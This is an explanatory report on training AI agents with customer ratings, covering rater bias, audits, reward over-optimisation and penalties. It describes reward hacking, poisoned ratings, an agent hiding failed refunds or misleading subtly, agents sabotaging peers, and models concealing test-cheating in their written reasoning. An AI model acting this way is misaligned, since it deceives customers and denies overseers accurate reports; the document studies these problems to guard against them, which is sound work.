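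The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. When 100 of them were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34%. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the ordinary ratings don't cancel the malicious ones because the two concern different subjects, which would also explain why the 98% can't offset the rule-benders. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

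The model repeated the false claims much less often on open questions, where it mostly fell back on what it had learned before. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its open answers contained the false claim. The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of open answers when 200 of 2,000 ratings were malicious. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows than to replace its knowledge with something new. They call the results with DPO comparable to those with KTO, although the 11% they report for two-option questions is far below the KTO figures.

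An earlier paper, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), also found that corrupting only 1% to 5% of the training comparisons could make models mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably. But the attackers in that study could insert whole pairs of answers, whereas a customer can only write requests and rate what the agent produces.

Hillel and colleagues used models with about 7 billion weights and could not test the safeguards in commercial systems, so their percentages are a poor guide to a large company's risk. The difference between facts and habits probably matters more for agents. A refund agent can already issue refunds, so learning to issue a forbidden one is more like learning to write insecure code than learning about an imaginary animal. Removing fake accounts would stop some rivals and pranksters, but not real customers who want the agent to bend a rule.

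## Making the ratings more accurate

Psychologists have tried for a century to get more accurate ratings from managers, and some of their methods could help with customers. But most of these methods are meant for raters who work for the organisation and can be given instructions, training or a second chance to rate. A customer usually rates the agent once, unpaid, and in a few seconds.

### Saying what each score means

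On a plain scale, each customer decides what four stars means. A behaviourally anchored scale describes specific conduct for each score. For the refund agent's accuracy, the lowest score might read "promised a refund without looking up the order" and the highest "checked the order, the rules and the payment before answering". The customer picks the description closest to what happened.

Smith and Kendall proposed such scales in 1963, but by 1980 Landy and Farr were so disappointed with the results that they called for a halt to research on scale design. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues doubt that verdict in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* (2012). Earlier studies had mostly counted signs of halo and leniency, which are weak evidence of whether a rating is accurate. A weakness of the anchors is that what the rater saw may match two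 descriptions or none. For example, an agent that looked up the order but promised the money before checking the rules fits neither description above.

Hoffman and colleagues added a definition of each quality to a rating form, with examples of effective and ineffective behaviour that weren't tied to any score. Bosses and subordinates rated managers entering a business course, using the ordinary form for 131 managers and the new one for 190 who came later. With the new form, specific qualities explained 31% of the variance in scores, up from 19%, and the average correlation between qualities fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Raters therefore seemed to separate the qualities better, but the two groups contained different managers, and the study had no independent measure of how well the managers worked.

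The team then ran a laboratory experiment in which 151 students rated the managers in two recorded meetings, and compared their ratings with scores that three experts had agreed on. Students whose form included the examples were more accurate than those whose form had only the definitions. A third group had no examples on the form but received 45 minutes of training, and was about as accurate as the group with examples. The examples accounted for about 18% of the variation in a combined measure of accuracy, and the training for about 19%.

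Printed examples suit customers better than most other remedies because they add only a few lines to the form. They would probably help less than in the laboratory, where a trainer read the form aloud. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search-dog handlers, found that a written list of benchmarks wasn't enough for at least some raters. Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) compared several formats and found none consistently best.

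Descriptions can also make people give the top score less often. *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports a randomised trial of new rating scales on an online labour platform. According to Stanford Engineering, verbal ratings stopped scores from clustering at the top, because clients hesitated to call someone the "best freelancer I ever hired" when it wasn't true. Clients still seldom chose the worst descriptions. These descriptions therefore help a developer tell good work from excellent work, but are less useful for identifying bad work. A customer who wrongly believes that a refund went through will also still honestly choose a positive description.

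### Training raters to a common standard

The simplest kind of rater training warns people about errors such as halo and leniency. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to this training, to training in accurate rating, to both or to neither. The warnings reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy, while the accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Borman had also found that training could reduce halo without improving accuracy. People who have just learned that similar scores are suspicious may spread their scores out even when a worker is equally good at everything.

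Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a shared standard. The trainer defines each quality to be rated and describes good, average and poor examples. The raters then score a practice video, compare their scores with those of experts, and hear the experts' reasons.

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the research on this method and three others, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. Accuracy improved by 0.83 standard deviations in the first analysis and 0.50 in the second, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.50 makes the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

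The gain also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Roch and colleagues found the largest gain in how closely the pattern of a rater's scores matched the experts' pattern. In Rosales Sánchez and colleagues' own studies, with 85 students and 42 employees, those who received all the main kinds of training combined came closest to the experts' scores for task performance. The student groups had only 15 to 19 members each, so this is weak evidence that the combination is better.

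A shop can't ask customers to complete 45 minutes of training before they rate a refund. Training isn't always desirable either, because it replaces the rater's own standard with the experts'. For example, a customer who marks a report down because their board dislikes charts gives the agent information the experts don't have. Training makes more sense for a company's own reviewers when the question has a correct answer, such as whether the agent followed the returns policy.

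### Asking for reasons and paying for accuracy

Raters may also take more care if they must defend their scores. In a 1995 experiment by Mero and Motowidlo, raters who had to justify their ratings were more accurate than raters who didn't.

The effect of accountability depends on whom the rater has to satisfy. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises research by Philip Tetlock, who found that people move towards the opinion of the person they answer to if they know that opinion, and think more carefully if they don't. Doyle's *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance* similarly distinguishes accountability that promotes accuracy from accountability that promotes appeasement.

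A shop could ask customers for one sentence of explanation, but should do so on a neutral page after the chat has ended. If the agent asks for the reason itself, the customer can easily guess which answer would count in its favor. The shop should also ask after every rating, not only after low ones as Uber did. Even a neutral request will reduce the number of responses.

Appraisal research offers much less guidance on paying raters for accuracy than on training them. *The social context of accountability* describes a laboratory study in which some raters expected a reward based on the quality of their ratings. Researchers can judge that quality in a laboratory by comparing the ratings with experts' scores of the same recorded performances. To judge a customer's rating of a refund, a shop would have to check the refund in its payment system, and it would then no longer need the customer's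 opinion on whether the refund worked. Paying customers to agree with one another would avoid the check, but it would reward them for guessing the popular answer, much as the boss in Prendergast's model rewards yes-men.

### Showing raters the evidence

Raters can also be inaccurate because they lack facts, which AI can help them find. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online raters to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were true. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, collected quotations and reached a verdict on each sentence. The researchers varied how much of the fact-checker's work the raters saw.

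On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, and raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did not do significantly better than raters without help. They did much better when the AI's verdict was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, because they trusted it too much.

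People and the AI worked best together when each handled the sentences they were better at judging. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. When groups of people who had seen the evidence decided the 280 doubtful ones by majority vote, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

The benefit of assistance did not last. By a later round, after more practice, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy. The earlier results are probably the better guide for customers who rate only once and get no practice, although, unlike customers, these raters were paid to read the evidence.

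For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to show the payment record next to the rating buttons, without stating that the refund succeeded. Customers could then see whether the money had left the shop's account. The record should come directly from the payment system, because an agent that chooses the evidence can learn to choose evidence that pleases customers.

### Forcing raters to differentiate

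A company can prevent everyone from getting top marks by requiring a fixed share of low grades, which is called a forced distribution. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) tested this in a laboratory where workers did a real task and received bonuses based on their supervisors' ratings. Workers produced about 6% to 12% more when supervisors had to give different grades than when supervisors could rate freely. The benefit was less clear if the participants had already worked under free ratings. When workers could easily sabotage one another, the forced distribution did harm.

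The experiment measured how hard people worked, so it doesn't show that forced grades are more accurate. Loberg, Nueesch and Foege (2021) knew of no other study that had compared forced distributions with letting supervisors decide how much their ratings should differ.

A customer who rates only one refund can't grade on a curve, but a developer can do it afterwards by ranking all the ratings and labeling the lowest fifth as bad. If 95 of 100 refunds succeeded, at least 15 of the 20 labeled bad would be successes, and training would discourage the agent from repeating those successes. If 90 of the 100 customers gave five stars, the developer would also have to choose ten of those five-star ratings arbitrarily to fill the lowest fifth.

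Workers can sabotage one another only if they can affect one another's results. A single refund agent has no rivals, but a company might rank several agents that share the same customer files. An agent could then improve its rank by leaving confusing notes for the others. Berger's experiment didn't test AI agents, so this is only a possibility, but it is a good reason to rank agents only on separate work.

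### Correcting for the rater

Instead of changing how people rate, a company can estimate how severe each rater is and adjust the scores. The best-known method is many-facet Rasch measurement, which John Linacre set out in a 1989 book. For a simple approval, the model can be written as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = q_v - d_t - s_r,$$

where *P* is the chance that rater *r* approves of version *v*'s work on task *t*. The three terms stand for the quality of the version, the difficulty of the task and the severity of the rater. For star ratings, the model adds a term for each step of the scale, since going from four stars to five may take more than going from three to four.

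The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so the same improvement can change different raters' approval rates by different amounts. Suppose a lenient rater approves of 80% of an agent's refunds, or odds of 4 to 1, and a severe rater approves of 50%, or 1 to 1. A new version that doubles the odds raises the lenient rater's approval to 89% and the severe rater's to 67%. The gains are 9 and 17 percentage points, but in the model they are the same improvement in quality.

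This example uses star ratings to show how the correction works. It assumes that the tasks are equally difficult, the ratings contain no random noise, and a rater's severity just subtracts from the score. Anna rates both versions of the agent, and Ben rates only the second.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Ben | – | 3.3 |
| Raw average | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The agent's raw average rating fell slightly, even though Anna's ratings rose by 0.5 stars. Ben was 1.2 stars harsher than Anna on version 2, so adding 1.2 to his score puts it on her scale. The corrected average rises from 4.0 to 4.5.

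Without Anna's rating of version 2, the company would have only her 4.0 for version 1 and Ben's 3.3 for version 2. The difference is

$$3.3 - 4.0 = (q_2 - q_1) - (s_{\text{Ben}} - s_{\text{Anna}}) = -0.7.$$

The agent could have stayed the same while Ben was 0.7 stars harsher than the other rater, or improved by 0.5 stars while he was 1.2 stars harsher. The raters could also be equally strict and the agent 0.7 stars worse. More data of this kind can't distinguish between these possibilities. Telling them apart requires the two raters to have rated some of the same versions, or to be linked by a chain of other raters in which each person shares some versions with the next.

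One-time customers break that chain. If 1,000 customers each leave one rating, every rating adds another unknown severity to estimate. Returning customers can link two versions, but few will rate both. If 2,000 customers use the agent before and after an update, and each has a 7% chance of leaving a rating each time, the company can expect about ten pairs of ratings. Randomly assigning customers to versions is therefore the more practical remedy.

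Even with overlapping raters, a company solves only part of the problem. If version 2 gets harder refund requests, Anna's scores will reflect both the change in the agent and the change in its tasks, so the company must assign tasks at random or give both versions the same ones. The correction also misses errors that all raters share, such as giving extra stars for a charming apology.

### An improvement hidden by a new reviewer

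Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found almost exactly this problem in Zara, a voice-and-video agent that interviews job candidates for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026 and scored them on nine qualities, such as conversation structure, delays and sound. The score for each quality was the share of checklist items the interview passed. The reviewers also gave an overall mark from 1 to 10 and noted any critical failure, such as a dropped session.

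One reviewer scored recordings from all 14 batches, working alone until 21 May. A second reviewer then joined and scored about half of each batch from then on, and a third scored part of one batch. In the batches they shared, the second reviewer's combined scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's. Batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

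From early May to mid-August, the raw average rose by 0.13 standard deviations, or by 0.48 after correction for the change of reviewers. Over the whole period, the raw scores showed almost no upward trend, while the corrected index rose by 0.53 standard deviations. It is reassuring that the first reviewer's scores, which need no such correction, rose at a similar rate.

A single correction for each reviewer would not have been enough, because the second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher about delays but only 0.13 harsher about conversation structure. Adding 0.79 to all of this reviewer's scores would have left the delay scores 0.61 too low and made the structure scores 0.66 too high. The same reviewer was also less likely to report a critical failure. The two reviewers agreed about events, such as whether the video froze, but disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long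 a pause is too long. Customers would probably also agree more on whether they had to contact the shop again than on how efficient the agent was.

A combined index can obscure serious problems even after correction. The index rose between March and August, although critical failures increased from 2.8% of interviews in March to a peak of 6.3% in May before falling to 2.5% in August. By contrast, in the channel where micro1 tested unreleased changes, the overall mark fell from 8.5 to 3.9 while the nine detailed scores hardly changed. The overall mark seems to have reflected a fault that the detailed scores didn't capture, although an overall impression can also distort detailed scores through the halo effect.

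Zhang and Esposito compared the scores with complaints that didn't pass through the reviewers. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. Interview tickets stayed roughly flat while the number of interviews about doubled. This is weak evidence that the agent improved, because candidates may have become less inclined to complain, and two steady trends can agree by coincidence.

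The correction has limits too. The gap between the two main reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, so their severity wasn't quite constant. If both had gradually relaxed their standards, the agent would have seemed to improve. The mix of candidates also changed during the study, and the recordings contained no information about who they were.

These paid reviewers scored hundreds of recordings with a detailed form, whereas the job candidates, Zara's actual users, would have given one rating each. The reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, or roughly $13 per recording, counting the 910 from the test channel. The agent conducted at least 32,000 interviews a week, so the firm reviewed well under 1% of them. A company can afford such reviews to check customers' ratings, but hardly to replace them.

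The check also goes out of date. Zara's scores shifted between recorded updates, most noticeably in late May, for reasons the firm's records don't explain. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a review, the firm could no longer have detected a change as large as the one around its biggest update. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks.

### Evaluating the evaluation

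In November, *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) proposed a system that keeps checking its own measurements. Ren and Ahn treat each score as a mixture of performance, the rater's bias and noise. They also assume that some outcomes are missing because users who fail without saying so tend to leave first. The system checks whether the agent ran correctly, did good work and followed its instructions, what the user experienced, and whether the result lasted. It also checks whether the data are genuine and whether the judges agree.

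In this system, an AI judge answers small factual questions, such as whether a reply covers every part of the request, instead of giving an overall score. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a result. If two AI judges disagree too often about a question, the system drops it until someone writes a better one.

Ren and Ahn tested this on SharpInsight, a Chinese-language business-analysis agent that they operate. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same 107 conversations. With the small questions, 86% of the variation in quality scores came from the agent's answers rather than from the judges or noise, compared with 81% when the judges gave a direct score from 1 to 5. Agreement on how the conversation went for the user improved more, from a kappa of 0.63 to 0.81.

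Two judges can agree and still be wrong, especially when the same company trained both. To save money, the system's first pass showed the judges only about 6% of the text of a typical long report, and they found no contradictions in about 90% of the reports. When they read 20 reports in full, they found contradictions in 19. Customers who skim a long report and approve it could easily miss the same contradictions.

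The audit also found that users were more likely to return within a week after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), even though return visits are a common measure of satisfaction. Many were repeating the failed request. When Ren and Ahn excluded these repeats, the figures were 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success, a difference within the margin of error. A developer who rewards an agent when users return may therefore be rewarding its failures.

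The second half of the loop turns findings into fixes and blocks a new version if any part of its performance gets clearly worse. In tests on past data, this check raised false alarms only 4.5% of the time. But with the agent's current traffic, it could reliably detect a rise in failed replies only if the rate went from 3.6% to about 6.8%. None of the proposed fixes had gone live, and nobody had checked the judges' answers against a reliable standard. The results show that the method can make evaluations more consistent and catch some of its own mistakes, but they don't yet show that it produces a better agent.

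## Limiting what the ratings can teach

Customers' ratings will still contain errors after a company has improved its forms and corrected for harsh reviewers. A developer who trains on them can limit how much the agent learns from these errors, but every method also discards some of what customers get right.

### Combining ratings with checks

Employers face a similar choice when they set pay. At the credit-report firm Dun & Bradstreet, salespeople earned no commission unless a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. In 1989 the firm was sued over claims that its salespeople had exaggerated customers' past usage to sell them more. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) worked out how an employer should combine an objective measure, such as subscription growth, with someone's opinion of the work.

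The welding-equipment maker Lincoln Electric relied heavily on both objective and subjective measures of performance. Its workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and the rest from a year-end bonus, which depended on a supervisor's view of their dependability, cooperation and other qualities. Productivity was more than twice the industry average. Baker and colleagues present the company as a case that fits their theory, but this doesn't establish that combining the two measures caused the high productivity.

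In this model, effort that adds one unit of real value adds μ units to the objective measure. The factor μ averages 1 but changes from job to job, and the worker knows it in advance. When μ is 2, effort earns twice the usual bonus, so the worker does too much, but when μ is near 0, the worker makes little effort. The more μ varies, the more the measure distorts the work and the smaller the best bonus becomes. An opinion can also introduce distortion, and as that grows, the best contract shifts weight from the opinion to the objective measure.

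Much of the theory concerns trust, because an employer can always deny that the work was good and keep the bonus. A training program applies the developer's formula automatically, so this problem disappears. If *v*_C is the variance of the distortion in an automatic check and *v*_R the variance of the distortion in customers' ratings, the best weights in the model are then

$$w_C = \frac{v_R}{v_C + v_R + v_C v_R}, \qquad w_R = \frac{v_C}{v_C + v_R + v_C v_R}.$$

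Suppose the check has a variance of 0.25 and the ratings have a variance of 1. The check gets a weight of 0.67 and the ratings get 0.17. Together they achieve 83% of what a perfect measure would, compared with 80% for the check alone and 50% for the ratings alone. If the check were as distorted as the ratings, using both would achieve 67%, compared with 50% for either alone. Ratings are therefore most useful where the checks are poor.

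This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two distortions are unrelated and that each measure is right on average. Customers and checks may miss the same faults, such as a security flaw in code that runs. Ratings will also be too high on average if an agent's charm earns it extra stars on every job.

The formula adds the two measures together, so a high rating can make up for failed work. A developer can prevent this with a gate, under which satisfaction counts only if the task passes the check. With *C* equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and satisfaction *S* between 0 and 1, the two rewards are

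$$R_{\text{sum}} = wC + (1-w)S, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = C \times S.$$

The refund agent would earn the following, if the sum gives each measure half the weight:

| What happens | Satisfaction | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund succeeds, friendly message | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Refund succeeds, plain message | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| Refund fails, agent admits it | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Refund fails, agent hides it | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |

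Under the sum, hiding a failure earns more than admitting it whenever satisfaction has any weight. If the check has less than 23% of the weight, a hidden failure also earns more than a plainly reported success. The gate removes the reward for hiding but gives the agent no reason to be honest, because hidden and admitted failures both earn nothing. A developer can add a small reward, such as 0.2, for reported failures. Success still earns more, so the agent has no reason to fail on purpose.

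The gate suits what companies and customers each know. A company can check its payment records to see whether the money arrived, and a customer knows whether they wanted a long explanation. Ratings are then used only to compare work that has passed the gate.

The gate prevents the agent from learning anything from customers about failed work or tasks without a check. If 20% of attempts pass, the gate discards 80% of the ratings, including complaints that explain what went wrong. The check also has to cover the shop's rules. If it tests only whether money reached the customer, it will pass a forbidden refund and fail a correct refusal.

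Agents can also game the check. Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments at the UK AI Security Institute in which passing a programming task's tests counted only if the model had also set out its reasoning in the required format. The researchers deliberately left weaknesses in the tests, one of which let a program pass by quitting before the tests ran. In one set of experiments, they described the weaknesses to four open models and told the models not to use them. All four still learned to use them in most runs.

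A person who sees how the agent passed its tests can correct the reward. Baker and colleagues analyse a supervisor who learns afterwards how distorted the measure was on a particular job and adjusts the bonus. If effort had counted double, the supervisor pays half the usual rate. A reviewer who finds that an agent tampered with its tests could cancel the credit for passing. Customers can seldom do this, so the company needs its own reviewers, and they can't inspect everything.

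### Auditing a sample

When a full check is too expensive for every job, the company can check some jobs and penalise the agent for any lie it finds. Suppose admitting a failure earns 0.2, hiding one earns 0.9, and a detected lie costs *L*, so the agent gets −*L* instead of 0.9. If *q* is the chance of detection, honesty pays when

$$(1-q) \times 0.9 - qL \le 0.2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q \ge \frac{0.7}{0.9 + L}.$$

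The company has to detect at least 37% of the lies when *L* = 1, but only 12% when *L* = 5. It can also lower the required rate by rewarding admitted failures more. With a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the required rate for *L* = 1 drops from 37% to 21%.

The company must randomly choose which jobs to audit, or at least choose them without regard to their ratings. Hidden failures get good ratings, so a company that audits only the jobs customers complain about will miss most of them.

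The calculation resembles what economists call the rational cheater model, in which employees cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose by it. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested the model by varying how closely a company monitored its call-centre employees. A significant fraction of the employees, but not all, behaved as the model predicts.

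Audits can work even if a language model doesn't consider its chance of being caught, because training averages the rewards of many attempts. With few attempts, that average can mislead. If a training batch contains ten lies that hide failures and the company detects 12% of such lies, there is a 28% chance that it detects none of them, in which case the batch will reinforce hiding failures.

Subtle lies cause more trouble, because *q* is the share of jobs audited multiplied by the chance that a reviewer recognises the lie. Suppose *L* = 5 and the company audits 20% of jobs. Its reviewers recognise 90% of crude lies, such as a claim that a failed refund went through, but only 10% of subtle ones, such as a vague message that omits the failure.

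| Response to a failure | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admits it | – | 0.20 |
| Lies crudely | 18% | −0.16 |
| Misleads subtly | 2% | 0.78 |

Training would replace crude lies with subtle ones, as happened with the booking assistants when Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations. The company would detect fewer lies and might conclude that its agent had become honest.

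Raising the penalty is a poor way to deter the subtle lies. At a 2% detection rate, the penalty *L* would have to be about 34, and one false accusation would then cancel the reward from nearly 38 successful refunds. Better audits would help more, because if reviewers can compare each message with the payment record and recognise 60% of subtle lies, the detection rate rises to 12% and the original penalty is just about enough.

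The company could also train only on audited jobs. A lie would then go undetected only if the reviewer missed it, so a modest penalty would be enough, but at an audit rate of 20% the agent would learn nothing from four fifths of its jobs. This may not matter much for refunds, since an automatic lookup costs almost nothing. For long reports or large software projects, the reviewer's time is likely to limit how much the agent can learn.

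### Stopping before quality falls

Even without audits, a developer can reduce the damage by training less hard on the ratings. The classic evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. They had it compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked its score from the original reward model, which they treated as the truth.

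The true score first rose and then fell, while the imitators' scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. When they optimised by generating *n* answers and picking the best-scoring one, the true gain was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. They chose this formula after trying up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the curve was *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and falls.

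In the first formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β. A developer who stops at half that distance still gets 75% of the maximum gain, while one who goes twice that distance ends up with no gain. If customers' ratings follow the same curve, stopping early is much safer than stopping late.

Random error in the ratings can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus unrelated, bell-shaped noise, and half of its variance is noise, then quality rises by 1 point on average for every 2-point gain in the score, and never declines. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the agent moves away from familiar behaviour. A refund agent might first earn better ratings by fixing its mistakes, and later, when few easy fixes remain, by flattery or other methods that its early customers never rated.

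Training directly on preferences, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on how far training could change them, relied more on simple features such as length. A tight limit therefore reduces the total change, but the remaining change may be cruder.

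How far it is safe to go depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simple model of the problem the average true gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, *K* the permitted KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. The logarithm arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting *K* grow in step with log(*pM*), since a smaller *K* wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimising.

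They tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The square root of the logarithm explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, although for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels. Under the formula with *p* set to 1, 500 times as much data raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

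These results concern too little data and random noise. The simulated rater did not prefer flattery to the truth, as customers may. More ratings from such customers would make an agent better at flattering them, so the formula doesn't justify training harder just because a company has a hundred million ratings. The experiments also chose among existing answers or reweighted them instead of training a new policy.

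### Small weights and penalties

A developer can limit how far the ratings move the model by giving them a small weight, as Meta did with heart reactions, by penalising distance from the starting model, or by stopping training early. In Gao's experiments, the penalty had no advantage over stopping early. Runs with different penalties reached the same true quality at the same distance from the starting model, and the penalty only made them converge sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

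Early stopping needs a measure of true quality, because predicted satisfaction keeps rising after true quality has peaked. A developer could set aside some refunds with verified outcomes, test each new version of the agent on them, and stop training when the success rate begins to fall. This takes fewer checks than verifying every training example. But stopping also ends useful improvements that are still under way, and no single stopping point is right for every behaviour. Flattery may become a problem long before the agent has learned to choose the right payment method.

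A penalty on average movement from the starting model also does little to prevent behaviour aimed at a few people. Suppose 2% of customers reward false promises, and the starting model makes such promises to them 1% of the time. Raising that rate to nearly 100% produces a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats in their conversations, but only 0.09 on average over all conversations. Picking the better of two replies for every customer would produce 0.19, more than twice as much. An overall limit that allows any worthwhile improvement will probably allow the false promises too, so the developer should measure movement separately for different kinds of customer.

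Golechha and colleagues found a less expected drawback when they compared no penalty with two sizes of penalty. Models learned to exploit the tests at most settings, but with a penalty, one of the larger models tended to write reasoning that described an honest attempt to solve the problem while its program cheated. Without a penalty, it discussed the cheating openly. The researchers offer only a tentative explanation, and the effect may not occur in commercial training, but a developer who adds a penalty can't assume the remaining faults will be as easy to find.

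### Keeping ratings out of the reward

Another safeguard is to keep the judge of customers' reactions frozen and separate from the agent, as Kongsilp did. The agent can still learn to exploit the judge's fixed mistakes, as happened with Gao's reward models, which were also frozen. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a judge of the model's written reasoning to the reward helped under light optimisation, so the amount of training matters here too.

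Allowing the judge to abstain makes the lessons more accurate but fewer. For example, a judge might correctly read 95% of 40 clear reactions but only 60% of 60 unclear ones. Using all 100 reactions would give 74 correct lessons and 26 wrong ones, while abstaining on the unclear reactions would give 38 correct lessons and 2 wrong ones. With abstention, however, the agent may learn mostly from blunt customers. Abstention also does not help when a customer clearly and sincerely approves of failed work.

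The strictest option is to leave ratings out of the reward and use them only to find faults and decide on releases. Suppose 200 customers in one week complain that their refunds never arrived. Staff look up the payments, find that the agent mishandles expired cards, and write a training task that rewards the agent when a program confirms that the refund arrived. Because ratings don't affect the reward, training doesn't push the agent to seek good ones by means other than good service, and they remain a fairly independent sign of trouble.

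A developer who builds 20 versions and always releases the best-rated one restores some of the pressure toward high ratings, though far less than training on the ratings would. A yes-or-no release decision can pass on at most one bit of information, so 26 decisions a year pass on at most 26 bits, whereas a training run may use ratings of millions of separate replies. A company that releases a new version every five hours makes about 1,750 decisions a year, so it loses some of the protection that comes from making few decisions.

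Ratings work better as a reason to delay a release than as a target to optimize. If satisfaction falls sharply, the company should find out why before it releases the new version, but it shouldn't release a version just because satisfaction rose if expert testers or outcome checks have found problems. OpenAI adopted much the same rule after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Using ratings only for monitoring substantially limits what the agent can learn from them. Engineers can investigate a common fault, but they won't write a training task for each customer who dislikes charts or wants shorter messages. The agent also improves only as fast as staff can work through the complaints. A refund agent probably loses little, since most of its value lies in getting the payment right. A writing assistant could lose most of the benefit of the ratings, because its customers are often the only judges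 of what they wanted.

### Penalties that teach silence

Audits, checks and monitors are more useful when the agent says openly what went wrong, but training can easily discourage this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run with a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of getting the reward without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model kept taking shortcuts but discussed them less, and the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

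Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

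This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which supports Google's view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it. One pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Customers' ratings can teach an agent to hide its failures without anyone making a mistake, because customers tend to rate an admitted failure lower than a hidden one. A developer who also deducts points whenever the agent reports a problem in its log strengthens this effect and will lose the easiest source of information about failures.

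OpenAI has tested a way to reward a model's admissions separately from its answers. *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to write a second output, the confession, after its main answer. The reward for the main answer depends on correctness, style, helpfulness and other qualities, while the reward for the confession depends only on honesty. If the model admits that it cheated on a test or ignored an instruction, the admission raises its reward.

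In one example, a model that was supposed to keep count in its answer added invented numbers to its sentences instead. Its confession stated that the counts were wrong. In stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it in 4.4% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*. As the model learned during training to fool a weak judge with its main answers, its confessions became more accurate.

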